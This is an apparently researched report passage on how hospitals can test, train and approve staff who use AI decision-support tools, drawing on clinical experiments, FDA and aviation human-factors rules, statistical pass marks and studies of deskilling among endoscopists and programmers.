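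The figures cover only the tool's best and worst predictions, so they do not estimate its effect on an ordinary ward. Rating concern is also quite different from deciding on treatment. Although the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether qualified staff would have resisted the bad predictions. The study is best read as a test of people with little clinical experience, for whom the harm from the worst predictions was larger than the benefit from the best.

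Experienced and junior doctors in a more realistic setting both did much better. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. In each of six scenarios, the doctor examined a patient with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw a recommendation that apparently came from an AI system, could change the doses, and said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

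The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves. Each doctor received six, of which four were safe and two were unsafe. The unsafe ones recommended far too much or far too little of one or both treatments. The first recommendation was always safe, so that doctors began with some trust in the system.

| | Juniors (under 5 years in intensive care) | Seniors (5 years or more) |
|---|---|---|
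| Stopped the unsafe recommendation | 79% | 83% |
| Stopped it or asked for a second opinion | 94% | 91% |
| How often they asked for a second opinion, all scenarios | 70% | 28% |

Only the difference in the last row is too large to be chance. Juniors seem to have made up for their inexperience by asking for help, and Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may be suitable for juniors only if senior advice is available. About six in 100 unsafe recommendations get past the juniors if a senior doctor always answers and always rejects the unsafe dose, compared with about 21 if nobody answers and the juniors act on their own judgement. A hospital that tests its juniors on a weekday afternoon, with a consultant in the next room, will measure the lower rate, but the rate may rise to the higher one at night if no senior doctor is available.

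Colleagues can worsen a doctor's decisions as well as improve them. After one of the two unsafe scenarios, the researcher playing the nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Only two of the 38 doctors were persuaded, but both were juniors who had been about to stop an unsafe recommendation.

The doctors probably did better than the nursing students for several reasons besides their training. They chose their own doses first, had no time pressure, and faced errors that Festor and colleagues had deliberately made extreme. The researchers acknowledge that this could overstate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice in practice. The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, so they may have stopped some of the unsafe ones because of a general tendency to reject recommendations. They looked longer at the AI's screen after unsafe recommendations than after safe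 ones, but they did not look longer at its explanations or go back to the chart or monitor more.

### How medical devices and aircraft set a minimum user

Manufacturers of infusion pumps and blood glucose meters have had to think about inexperienced users for much longer than AI suppliers have. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices, and its guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) covers how to test whether people can use them safely. The guidance is not binding, but it sets out what the agency expects to see.

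A manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, which are those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. It then watches people perform them in realistic conditions, which may include dim light, several alarms at once and interruptions. Each distinct user group needs at least 15 participants. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks, or if differences in knowledge, experience or expertise could affect how they use the device. Professionals and lay people are always separate groups, so nurses' good results cannot offset poor results among patients' relatives.

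Several of the FDA's rules are meant to keep tests from making a product look better than it is. The manufacturer has to define success for each task before testing, and its own employees should not take part. Participants should get the same training as real users, or none if most real users will get none. Some time should pass between the training and the test because people forget. If participants still make serious errors and the manufacturer proposes more training as the fix, it has to show with new data that the extra training works.

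IEC 62366-1, the international standard for designing medical devices that people can use safely, takes a similar approach. MedDeviceGuide, a website for device makers, gives the example of a clinician twelve hours into a shift in a noisy intensive-care unit, whom it describes as "a normal user operating under normal conditions". On this view, a tool fails the test if it works only for rested staff.

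When these methods are applied to AI decision support, testers also have to include wrong advice on purpose, to test how users rely on the tool. A usability test can show that a nurse finds the right screen, reads the score correctly and enters the patient's weight in kilograms, but she could do all of that and still follow a wrong score. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples comes closer to this problem. In it, a user ignores a genuine warning because the device has given so many false ones.

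Aviation authorities limit how much skill an aeroplane may demand of its pilot. The US rules for large passenger aircraft, published online in the eCFR, require that pilots can move smoothly from one flight condition to another "without exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength", even after the sudden failure of the most critical engine. Another rule requires that crews of average skill can carry out certain take-off and landing procedures consistently, with an allowance for delays reasonably expected in service. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Human Factors* lists similar provisions for small aeroplanes and helicopters, and a rule for light-sport aircraft, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Control and maneuverability* (2025), repeats the wording about exceptional skill.

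Testing a system with users of average skill may not show whether the least skilled user can operate it safely. This approach works in aviation because licensing keeps unqualified people out of the cockpit, so the average crew is highly trained. A hospital tool may be open to anyone with a password, including an agency nurse on her first night. The hospital therefore has to test the tool with less skilled users or control who logs in.

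A rule of this kind also depends on good evidence about what ordinary operators do. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) concerns two 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

Boeing's safety assessment relied on assumptions about how quickly pilots would recognise unintended MCAS activation and what they would do. The NTSB found that the pilots in the two accidents did not respond as assumed. "We have found a gap," its chairman said of the assumptions (AIN, *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB*, 2019). FAA guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction on what happens when several alerts go off together. Aerospace America reports that the combination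 of alerts in the accidents did not lead the pilots to carry out the correct procedure immediately.

MCAS acted on its own instead of advising anyone, so it was not decision support. But a hospital makes the same kind of assumption if it writes in its risk assessment that "the nurse will notice" when a score doesn't fit the patient. Somebody has to check whether nurses do notice while the phone is ringing and two other alarms are sounding.

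The news site HeraldNet reported a suggestion that tests should include regular airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots. Coaching the participants can also undermine a test. Republican staff of the US Senate's commerce committee alleged in a report that Boeing officials had "inappropriately coached" test pilots when the aircraft was retested after the crashes, according to the US broadcaster Voice of America. They accused Boeing and the FAA of wanting to confirm an old assumption about reaction times. The FAA said the report contained unsubstantiated allegations, according to the German broadcaster DW.

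### A procedure for a hospital or supplier

These precedents and experiments suggest a workable procedure, though nobody has yet shown that hospitals that follow it have fewer accidents.

The tester first lists the people who will actually use the tool. Rotas and login records are a better guide than the supplier's description of the intended user. For a tool that ward nurses use to judge whether a patient needs a doctor immediately, the list might include nurses with years on the ward, newly qualified nurses, and agency nurses who cover sickness. If agency nurses usually miss the training session, the test should include agency nurses who haven't attended it.

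Each group then does the task without the tool. Testers need this baseline to tell whether the tool helps or harms, though the step is easy to skip.

Next, each group works with the tool on cases where its advice is right, wrong or missing, either because an alarm fails to sound or because the tool is down. The same patient can appear in several versions, as in the experiment with radiology residents, as long as nobody sees more than one. A few correct answers at the start let people build the trust they would have in practice. The wrong advice should include mistakes the tool has made in real use, because an invented error may be too easy to spot. If the tool is an LLM, participants should type their own questions, since the trial with members of the public showed how much can go wrong before there is an answer to check.

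A test will usually need to include more wrong advice than the tool gives in ordinary use, so that the tester gets enough information about such cases. The tester then has to weight the results by how often each situation occurs in practice. In the following invented example, the tool's advice is right in 85% of cases, wrong in 10% and missing in 5%.

| Group and share of all decisions | Alone | Right advice | Wrong advice | Missing advice | With the tool, weighted | Change |
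|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced ward nurses (60%) | 84% | 92% | 74% | 76% | 89.4% | +5.4 points |
| Newly qualified nurses (30%) | 72% | 88% | 42% | 50% | 81.5% | +9.5 points |
| Agency nurses (10%) | 78% | 84% | 35% | 40% | 76.9% | −1.1 points |
| Everyone | 79.8% | 90.0% | 60.5% | 64.6% | 85.8% | +6.0 points |

The tool makes the agency nurses slightly worse, even though the bottom row would look good in a report to the hospital's board. These nurses do better than the newly qualified nurses when neither group uses the tool, but they have never seen the tool fail. The "least experienced" users can therefore be different people depending on whether the problem is domain expertise or experience with the tool, and a tester who guesses in advance which group is weakest may leave out the group that the tool makes worse.

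The report should also give the worst results within each group. Newcomers could average 88% with right and wrong advice combined, even if nearly all of them made the same mistake by following the tool's advice on one kind of patient, such as people whose medicines keep their pulse slow.

#### When does a tool start to do harm?

Let *R* be a group's accuracy with right advice, *W* its accuracy with wrong advice, *U* its unaided accuracy and *e* the share of advice that is wrong. With the tool, the group's accuracy is *R* − (*R* − *W*)*e*. The tool does more harm than good once *e* is greater than

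(*R* − *U*) / (*R* − *W*).

In the mammography experiment, the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy with the tool was 79.7 − 59.9*e* percent, where *e* is the fraction of the tool's suggestions that are wrong. The experiment did not measure their accuracy without the tool. If that were 70%, the tool would lower their accuracy once more than about 16% (9.7/59.9) of its suggestions were wrong, and in the experiment 30% were.

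| Assumed unaided accuracy | Harmful to inexperienced radiologists above | Harmful to very experienced radiologists above |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 25% wrong | 47% wrong |
| 70% | 16% wrong | 33% wrong |
| 75% | 8% wrong | 20% wrong |
| 80% | Always harmful | 6% wrong |

Very experienced radiologists would presumably be more accurate than inexperienced ones without the tool, so the fair comparison is between different rows. If the inexperienced group scored 70% alone and the very experienced group 80%, the tool would start to harm the very experienced group first, because they had less to gain from it. A small change in unaided accuracy changes the limit a lot, so if a hospital guesses its radiologists' unaided accuracy, its result is more or less a guess too.

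The skin-disease study by Xu and colleagues did measure how well people performed without the tool. For lay people who saw LLM explanations, the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice would cancel out if the tool were wrong 13.4/(13.4 + 21.1), or about 39%, of the time. The tool was wrong about a sixth of the time, well below that limit, so the average lay person did better with it than alone.

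The first formula treats unaided accuracy as the same whether the tool is right or wrong, but the nursing study showed that it may differ. Suppose the inexperienced radiologists, without the tool, are right on 70% of the images it gets right and 90% of those it gets wrong. Each piece of correct advice then adds 9.7 points, each piece of wrong advice subtracts 70.2, and the limit drops from 16% to about 12%. Testers therefore need unaided results on the same cases, separated by whether the tool was right or wrong.

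People may also be less careful with a better tool, so *R* and *W* can change with *e*. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, tried to account for this with a simulation in which reliance depends on the tool's accuracy, the nurse's experience and the difficulty of the task. In the simulation, the error rate is reliance multiplied by the share of advice that is wrong. For novices on complex tasks, the tool had to be about 89% accurate to keep the error rate under 10%, and about 78% to keep it under 20%.

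Tajima presents these thresholds as illustrations, and they are not a sound basis for buying a tool. The data on reliance came from lay people predicting the results of speed dates. Tajima assumed the effect of experience based on other literature, so the simulation cannot confirm that novices need a more accurate tool. It also leaves out mistakes from rejecting good advice and does not compare the result with how nurses do alone. That comparison matters because a 10% error rate would be a large improvement for a group that is wrong 30% of the time without help.

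#### Setting the pass mark

The hospital should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results, because by the time it runs a test, it may have signed a contract and announced the new system. The Ohio State researchers say the tools they tested had looked impressive in isolation, which put organisations under considerable pressure to deploy them.

A reasonable pass mark requires every group to do at least as well with the tool as without it, even if the tool is wrong somewhat more often than the supplier expects. The hospital should also set a separate limit for errors that could kill someone, such as sending away a patient with sepsis. Otherwise a tool that prevents many unnecessary phone calls could pass despite causing a few deaths.

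#### How many people does the test need?

A small test can fail to reveal a common error. If 18% of newly qualified nurses would miss a dangerous piece of wrong advice, all the nurses in a sample of 15 would still catch it about one time in 20 (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). If none of *n* people fail, the upper limit for the true failure rate, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| People tested, none of whom fails | The true failure rate could still be |
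|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Testing 15 people on ten cases each is not the same as testing 150 people, because someone who trusts the tool too much will probably do so in all ten cases.

The FDA's minimum of 15 participants applies to tests that it says are meant to find faults in the design, not to measure how often people make a particular error. The number comes from an experiment in which 60 people used a piece of software, and samples of 15 of them ran into at least 90% of its known problems, and 97% on average. A test with 15 people is a good way to discover that a green light reassures newcomers, but it can't show that this happens rarely.

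A test that allows no failures can reject an acceptable tool. Suppose a hospital will accept a failure rate of up to 5%, so it tests 59 people and requires zero failures. A tool with a true failure rate of 2% would pass only about 30% of the time. Testing 181 people and allowing up to four failures gives the same protection against a bad tool, and the tool with the 2% failure rate would pass about 70% of the time.

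Small differences in average accuracy are even harder to establish. In the invented ward example, the agency nurses lost 1.1 points. Even with 600 decisions, from thirty nurses judging 20 patients each, the margin of error on their score would be more than three points either way. In the real intensive-care experiment, Festor and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for how often juniors stop unsafe advice was also too wide to show small differences, running from 65% to 93%. A small test can still detect effects as large as the collapse in the nursing students' performance.

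Few hospitals could find 181 newly qualified nurses for a test, but a supplier could by pooling participants from many hospitals. Each hospital could then test the system with a smaller number of its own staff to look for local problems. The Ohio State researchers recruited their 450 students by making the test part of a course. Most of their earlier projects had 20 to 30 participants, and they say joint testing is slow and expensive compared with running an algorithm on stored data.

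#### Testing again after a change

A software update can make test results out of date. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) sets out the kinds of test that LLMs in nuclear power need at each stage, from preparing the data to monitoring the finished system. Before deployment, the developer has to check, among other things, whether the system works for users on actual tasks, and after deployment, whether it still does. The amount of testing depends on the risk, so a minor update to a well-established model may need only a limited check.

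The framework specifies when people should take part in a test, but not how inexperienced they should be or what score they should reach. A control room that adopted it would still have to add trainees and stand-ins to the list of users.

### What should happen after a failed test?

The FDA prefers to change the design first, then add protective measures such as alerts, and rely on instructions and training last. If the agency nurses in the example take a lack of advice as a good sign, the tool could show "not assessed" whenever it has no advice. The hospital would then retest the part that changed. The FDA does not accept a promise to fix the problem in the next version if the fault could cause harm that a redesign could reduce.

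The repeat test needs new cases. Morey, Rayo and Woods warn in AI Frontiers that fixing the failures found in a test leaves the ones it missed and can introduce others. They would put more effort into helping people recognise and recover from errors that nobody predicted.

Sometimes the test causes the error, for instance when participants ignore an alarm because they know the patient is a mannequin. The FDA accepts such explanations, but treats a large number of them as a sign that the test was too unrealistic and may need repeating.

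If a redesign does not help enough, the hospital can restrict the tool to the groups that passed. The restriction does little unless the software enforces it, because a stand-in who finds the tool open on the screen will use it. The hospital also has to plan for nights when nobody on duty is qualified to use the tool. In the example, agency nurses would go back to working without it, and they performed slightly better that way.

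Supervision is another possibility. The intensive-care experiment offers some support for it, because juniors often asked for a second opinion. The hospital should test supervision as it will work in practice, with the senior doctor busy elsewhere and taking ten minutes to ring back. The senior doctor also needs to look at the patient or the chart. Seniors in the experiment failed to stop about one unsafe recommendation in six, so asking them only whether the AI's dose seems all right adds less protection than it appears to.

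When none of this works, the hospital should not use the tool for that decision. The FDA allows some remaining risk, since no device is free of it, but the manufacturer has to show that it could not practicably reduce the errors further and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Employers may also have legal duties to patients and staff that rule out a risk they would otherwise accept.

### Does the weakest user get a veto?

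A standard set by the least experienced user could deny everyone else a useful tool. In the ward example, for every 1,000 decisions, the tool prevents about 32 errors by experienced nurses and 28 or 29 by newly qualified ones, but leads agency nurses to make about one more. Withholding it from the whole ward would therefore prevent about one error but allow about 60 others.

The hospital rarely has to make an all-or-nothing decision, though this is a good argument against one. It can keep the tool for the 90% of decisions where it helps and lock it for agency nurses until they have had some practice, but it would not know to do this if it had not tested the groups separately.

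The objection is stronger against pass marks that ignore how well people do without the tool. Newly qualified nurses are right 81.5% of the time with the tool, while experienced nurses are right 84% of the time without it. A rule that every user must reach 84% would take the tool away from the newly qualified nurses, who gain most from it. A rule that nobody may do worse when the advice is wrong would exclude nearly every tool in the experiments described so far. Comparing each group with its own unaided performance avoids both mistakes, unless the hospital has a better alternative to an unaided novice, such as an experienced nurse on the next ward.

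The calculation changes if some errors are much worse than others. Newly qualified nurses' accuracy drops from 72% when they work alone to 42% when the tool gives wrong advice. If most of the errors the tool prevents are unnecessary calls to a doctor, and most of those it causes are missed emergencies, an average gain of 9.5 points could still leave patients worse off. In that case, a limit on dangerous errors should be able to stop deployment to that group, however large the average gain.

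A developer who offers a tool to the public can't choose its users or send them to a supervisor. Lay people in the skin-disease study benefited on average despite the harm from wrong advice, but those who know least about skin cancer may be the most likely to have nobody else to ask. The interests of different users therefore conflict. A developer could reduce the conflict by having the app refer anyone with a changing mole to a doctor, whatever its assessment, though this would lead to some unnecessary appointments.

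## How should operators be prepared, approved and kept in practice?

If newcomers do worse with a tool than without it, a hospital can lock them out of it until they have had some practice. It then has to decide what they should practise, how good they must be before they use the tool on patients, and how to tell if they later get worse.

Stanford Medicine, a US hospital group, gives its clinicians an LLM called ChatEHR that answers questions about a patient's whole medical record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pilot grew from 15 users in January 2025 to about 150 by June. In September, Stanford opened the tool to about 7,000 physicians and other clinicians. New users watch a video that covers the main features, gives tips on writing prompts and stresses that they should verify answers before making decisions.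 By the time of the paper, 1,075 people had completed this training. Of 114 who gave their opinion of the video, 99 said it had prepared them, but Shah and colleagues report no test of whether it had.

The US Army is also moving quickly to train soldiers on its Maven Smart System, which uses AI to process battlefield data, including images and video. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) describes plans for a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for the soldiers who operate it, after a week of lessons for instructors in February. The lead for the training plan said the Army was fielding Maven "so fast" that it had to deliver training as quickly as possible. *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (Mission Command Center of Excellence, 2026) reports that a training and assessment team spent five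 days with a support unit in Puerto Rico in June, just before an eight-day exercise.

Eight hours may be enough to teach the controls to someone who already knows the job. But it is very little time for learning to recognize when the system is wrong, given that Hawley thought Patriot operators needed years.

### A training programme in order

The programme below draws on aviation, nuclear power and the experiments described earlier. No trial described here has tested the whole sequence.

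Preparing operators starts with analysing their work, which nuclear engineers do through task analysis. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, by two human-factors specialists at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes this as identifying what operators must perceive, decide and do (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026). In the advanced reactors it discusses, operators may do little by hand on a normal day but still have to perform rare, critical tasks. The analysis finds these tasks so that training can include them. For a nurse with an alarm that predicts deterioration, one such task is recognising a very sick patient whom the alarm has not flagged. If the alarm is usually right, ordinary shifts may offer little practice at this.

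The next step is to measure how well each trainee does the job without the tool. Anyone who falls short gets further ordinary training before using it. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy similarly recommends that doctors who examine the bowel with a camera gain basic competence in standard procedures before they have lessons on AI (position statement by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*). The hospital also needs the unaided score as a baseline so that it can tell later whether someone's skill has faded.

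Trainees then study the tool's known failures, using cases from their own workplace. For example, when Stanford staff reviewed ChatEHR's summaries during the pilot, most of the errors were events in the wrong order, confused numbers such as laboratory values, actions credited to the wrong person, or mistaken inferences about the plan of care. A lesson could give trainees ten summaries from their own department, and the records behind them, and ask them to find the errors. This would prepare them better than a general reminder to verify everything, because they would learn to look first at dates and numbers.

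Operators should next practise with seeded errors. Pilots and reactor operators do this in simulators, where an instructor can safely repeat a rare failure several times in a morning. Morrow and Hughes Green call regular training, realistic simulation and scenario-based practice essential for keeping operators ready for rare emergencies. A hospital can do much of this with old cases on an ordinary computer. The seeded errors should include both false alarms and missed problems, because practice with one does not reliably protect against the other. For an LLM, some faults should be in the input, such as an outdated medication list that the trainee has to notice before asking a question. In some sessions the tool should also fail halfway through, so that trainees practise taking over a case they have only partly followed.

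A trainee who passes a test gets approval for a defined scope. Airline pilots qualify for a particular type of aircraft, and approval for an AI tool can be as specific. It might be limited to adults on general medical wards, one version of the software with its standard settings, and shifts when a doctor is in the building. A nurse who moves to the children's ward would need another test there.

The newcomer should then work under supervision for her first weeks of real use. The supervisor should review cases where she agreed with the tool as well as those where she overrode it, because omission errors don't appear among the overrides. She should record her decision before the supervisor comments, so that the hospital can judge her performance separately from the supervisor's.

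#### After an update

Some of the preparation and approval has to be repeated whenever the supplier changes the model or the hospital changes its settings. When the underlying LLM changes, Stanford reruns a set of test cases for each of its "automations", which are fixed tasks such as screening patients for transfer to another unit. These tests show whether the software still works, but the staff may have learned to watch for errors it no longer makes.

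Suppose the old version of a tool is wrong on 15 of 200 local cases and the new version on ten, with only four errors in common. Although the new version looks safer, staff used to the old one will distrust it in 11 cases where it is now right, and may trust it in six where it is newly wrong. The hospital should compare the errors case by case and send operators the six new ones. A short note may be enough if these resemble the old errors, but operators need practice with them and a fresh test if they are a new kind or could kill someone.

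### How hard should the approval test be?

A short test lets through many people who are not ready. Suppose a hospital wants operators who catch about 90% of the tool's errors, and it tests trainees on ten errors and passes anyone who catches at least eight. A trainee who normally catches only 60% will still pass by luck about one time in six. If the test has 30 errors and the same 80% pass mark, that trainee will pass about one time in 60.

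If each error is equally hard and the trainee catches a share *p* of them in the long run, the chance of passing the longer test is

Σ C(30, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(30 − *k*), for *k* from 24 to 30,

where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* errors out of 30.

| Errors the trainee catches in the long run | Chance of passing "8 of 10" | Chance of passing "24 of 30" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 2% |
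| 70% | 38% | 16% |
| 80% | 68% | 61% |
| 90% | 93% | 97% |

Strong trainees are also less likely to fail the longer test through bad luck. Neither test is much use for judging a trainee whose ability is right at the pass mark, so a hospital that does not want operators who catch only 80% of errors has to set the mark higher.

Resits make a short test even weaker. Someone who catches 60% of errors has a 42% chance of passing the "8 of 10" test at least once in three attempts, compared with 5% for the "24 of 30" test. Resits also need new cases, or the trainee may remember the answers.

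A test needs cases where the tool's advice is right as well as cases where it is wrong, with a separate pass mark for each. If the test had only 30 errors, a trainee could get a perfect score by rejecting everything the tool suggests, though on the ward she would also reject all its good advice. With 30 cases of each kind, she might have to catch at least 24 errors and accept at least 24 pieces of good advice. A trainee who rejects everything or accepts everything would then fail, and one who tosses a coin for each case would have about one chance in two million of passing both parts. A good operator who has a 90% chance of judging each case correctly would still pass about 95% of the time.

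The two scores have to stay separate. If the hospital added them together and set the pass mark at 48 out of 60, a trainee could pass by accepting all 30 pieces of good advice but catching only 18 of the 30 errors (60%).

The same problem can arise among the errors themselves. Suppose 12 of the 30 are wrong numbers, 12 are wrong dates and six are missing drugs. A trainee who catches every wrong number and date but never notices a missing drug scores 24 and passes. The test should therefore set a separate minimum score for each dangerous type of error. It should also count an error as caught only if the trainee's final decision is right, because replacing one wrong dose with another does not help the patient.

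At three minutes a case, 60 cases take three hours, so many employers will want a shorter test. They could spread the cases over several practice sessions and count the later ones towards approval. The test would still contain more tool errors than ordinary work, and people look harder when they know they are being tested. An operator who passes has shown that she can catch the errors, but she may still miss one on a quiet night shift after 200 correct alarms.

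### Do experts lose their skill?

An approved operator may also get worse at the task itself. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to mark possible growths. As part of a trial, the AI turned on automatically on some days and was off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those from AI-free days in the three months after.

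Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). These doctors had been in practice for almost 28 years on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or not, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those with and without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested this increase in workload as a possible cause. The later patients were also slightly younger,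 which makes adenomas less likely, but more were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

Lost skill alone does not easily explain another of the study's results. On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. Randomised trials had suggested that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. Perhaps busier schedules or a different mix of patients lowered detection on all days, with or without AI. Or the doctors may have become less attentive on all days, and the AI made up for only part of the decline.

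Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

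| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors clearly benefited from the AI, and neither group performed significantly better or worse after it was removed than before it was introduced. The result for experienced doctors is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate.

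The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were studied, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors no longer use AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused without it. If so, the Polish doctors could still find adenomas but were looking less carefully, and attention can return faster than a forgotten skill.

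The studies also counted different things. In Poland, doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). The missed growths may therefore have been mostly small, and the Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm.

Critics accepted that the Polish result mattered but disagreed about its meaning. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation" in a letter of the same title. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and give more attention to the rest, which is unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent or misleading. That is reasonable for arithmetic, which few people need to do by hand, but less reassuring for colonoscopy, because a doctor needs the same skill to find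 the growths that the AI fails to mark. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials. The evidence so far justifies regularly measuring how well staff perform without AI, but not telling experienced staff that AI will ruin their skills.

### Trainees who never acquire the skill

An expert's earlier results can show that her skill has faded. But a trainee who has always worked with the tool may never acquire the skill, and her good results with the tool can hide this from everyone, including herself.

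In research for the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) tested this with 52 mostly junior software engineers. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python programming library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for help, and could even ask it for the complete, correct code. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

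In Anthropic's summary, engineers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who didn't. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this could be due to chance. The largest gap was on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the skill someone would need to check an AI's work. Engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and the researchers think this is how they learned.

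How people used the assistant seemed to matter as well. Seven engineers who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who had it write everything averaged 39%. The engineers chose these approaches themselves, so the more capable ones may have preferred to write their own code. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and the researchers had told everyone to work as fast as possible. The experiment is good evidence that people can finish a job with AI and learn less from it, but it did not measure how skilled they would be after a year.

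*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found similar results with logic puzzles. People took a test without AI, practised with AI available on request, and then took another test without it. Those who had asked for help did worse on the final test, and people asked more often when help cost them less. People who were struggling may also have been more likely to ask.

The results for the less experienced Norwegian doctors do not answer this question for medicine. Each doctor had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so they already had the basic skill. They also gained about 17 months of experience between the first and third phases. Without a comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI, nobody can tell whether they would have improved more without it. Some did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and one did only 14.

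### Which remedies have people tried?

The most common suggestion is that operators sometimes work without the tool. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule "AI-off practice", in simulation or routine work. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter printed beside theirs, ask for the same practice in training new specialists, along with structured tests of competence.

The Polish centres had in effect already tried AI-free days. Nearly half of the later colonoscopies in the study took place on days when the AI was off, and detection fell in those colonoscopies. If the fall was a real loss of skill or attention, AI-free days did not prevent it. But nobody had designed those days as practice, and the doctors had no target for them and no feedback on what they had missed. AI-off sessions would probably work better with feedback, for example on recorded examinations where the answer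 is known.

Practice sessions without AI can also lead to missed polyps. In Norway, less experienced doctors found a polyp of 5 mm or more in about eight more patients per 100 when they had AI. Unaided practice therefore poses the greatest risk to the patients of the trainees who need it most. A trainer could reduce the risk by watching the AI's marks on a second screen and speaking up before the camera moves on. AI made no significant difference for the experienced doctors, so turning it off would have done their patients little harm.

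Rotation means that staff alternate between posts with the tool and posts without it, spending weeks or months in each. None of the studies described here tested it as a remedy. The Norwegian trial comes closest, because its doctors worked with AI for months and then without it for months, and showed no clear loss after the switch. Rotation is also hard to arrange once every ward has the tool.

Regular unaided tests have been used longest outside medicine. Airlines bring pilots back to the simulator throughout their careers, partly because manual flying skills fade with disuse. A test shows who needs practice, and expecting one gives people a reason to keep practising, although a test alone does not restore a skill.

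Competitive programming offers some evidence that unaided tests can distinguish people who use AI to practise more effectively from those who let it practise for them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a website that does not enforce any limit on AI. Most users improved more slowly if their practice records showed stronger signs of AI use, but there was no such relationship among users linked to the teams for two major contests. The study's explanation is that qualifying for these contests requires real skill, which admits the first group and keeps out the second. This is only one reading of the pattern, because the study did not assign anyone to use AI, but it supports testing trainees without the tool instead of judging them by their assisted work.

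For trainees, the most direct remedy is to delay the tool. *Training future endoscopists*, a survey of US specialists in training, proposes that trainees meet a clear benchmark for finding polyps by eye before they get AI, practise with it in simulation before using it on real patients, and then be exposed to it gradually, but it does not report results from these steps. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, a US hospital group, already scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees.

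| Remedy | What people have tried | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Periods without the tool | AI-free days in Poland, set up for a trial. Unaided detection still fell. | Planned sessions with feedback |
| Rotation | Months with AI and then months without it in Norway, with no clear loss | Rotation as a regular staffing policy |
| Regular unaided tests | Simulator checks in aviation, and contests that ban AI | Separate hospital audits with and without AI |
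| Delaying the tool for trainees | Scrutiny of tools before trainees get them | An unaided benchmark, then gradual exposure |

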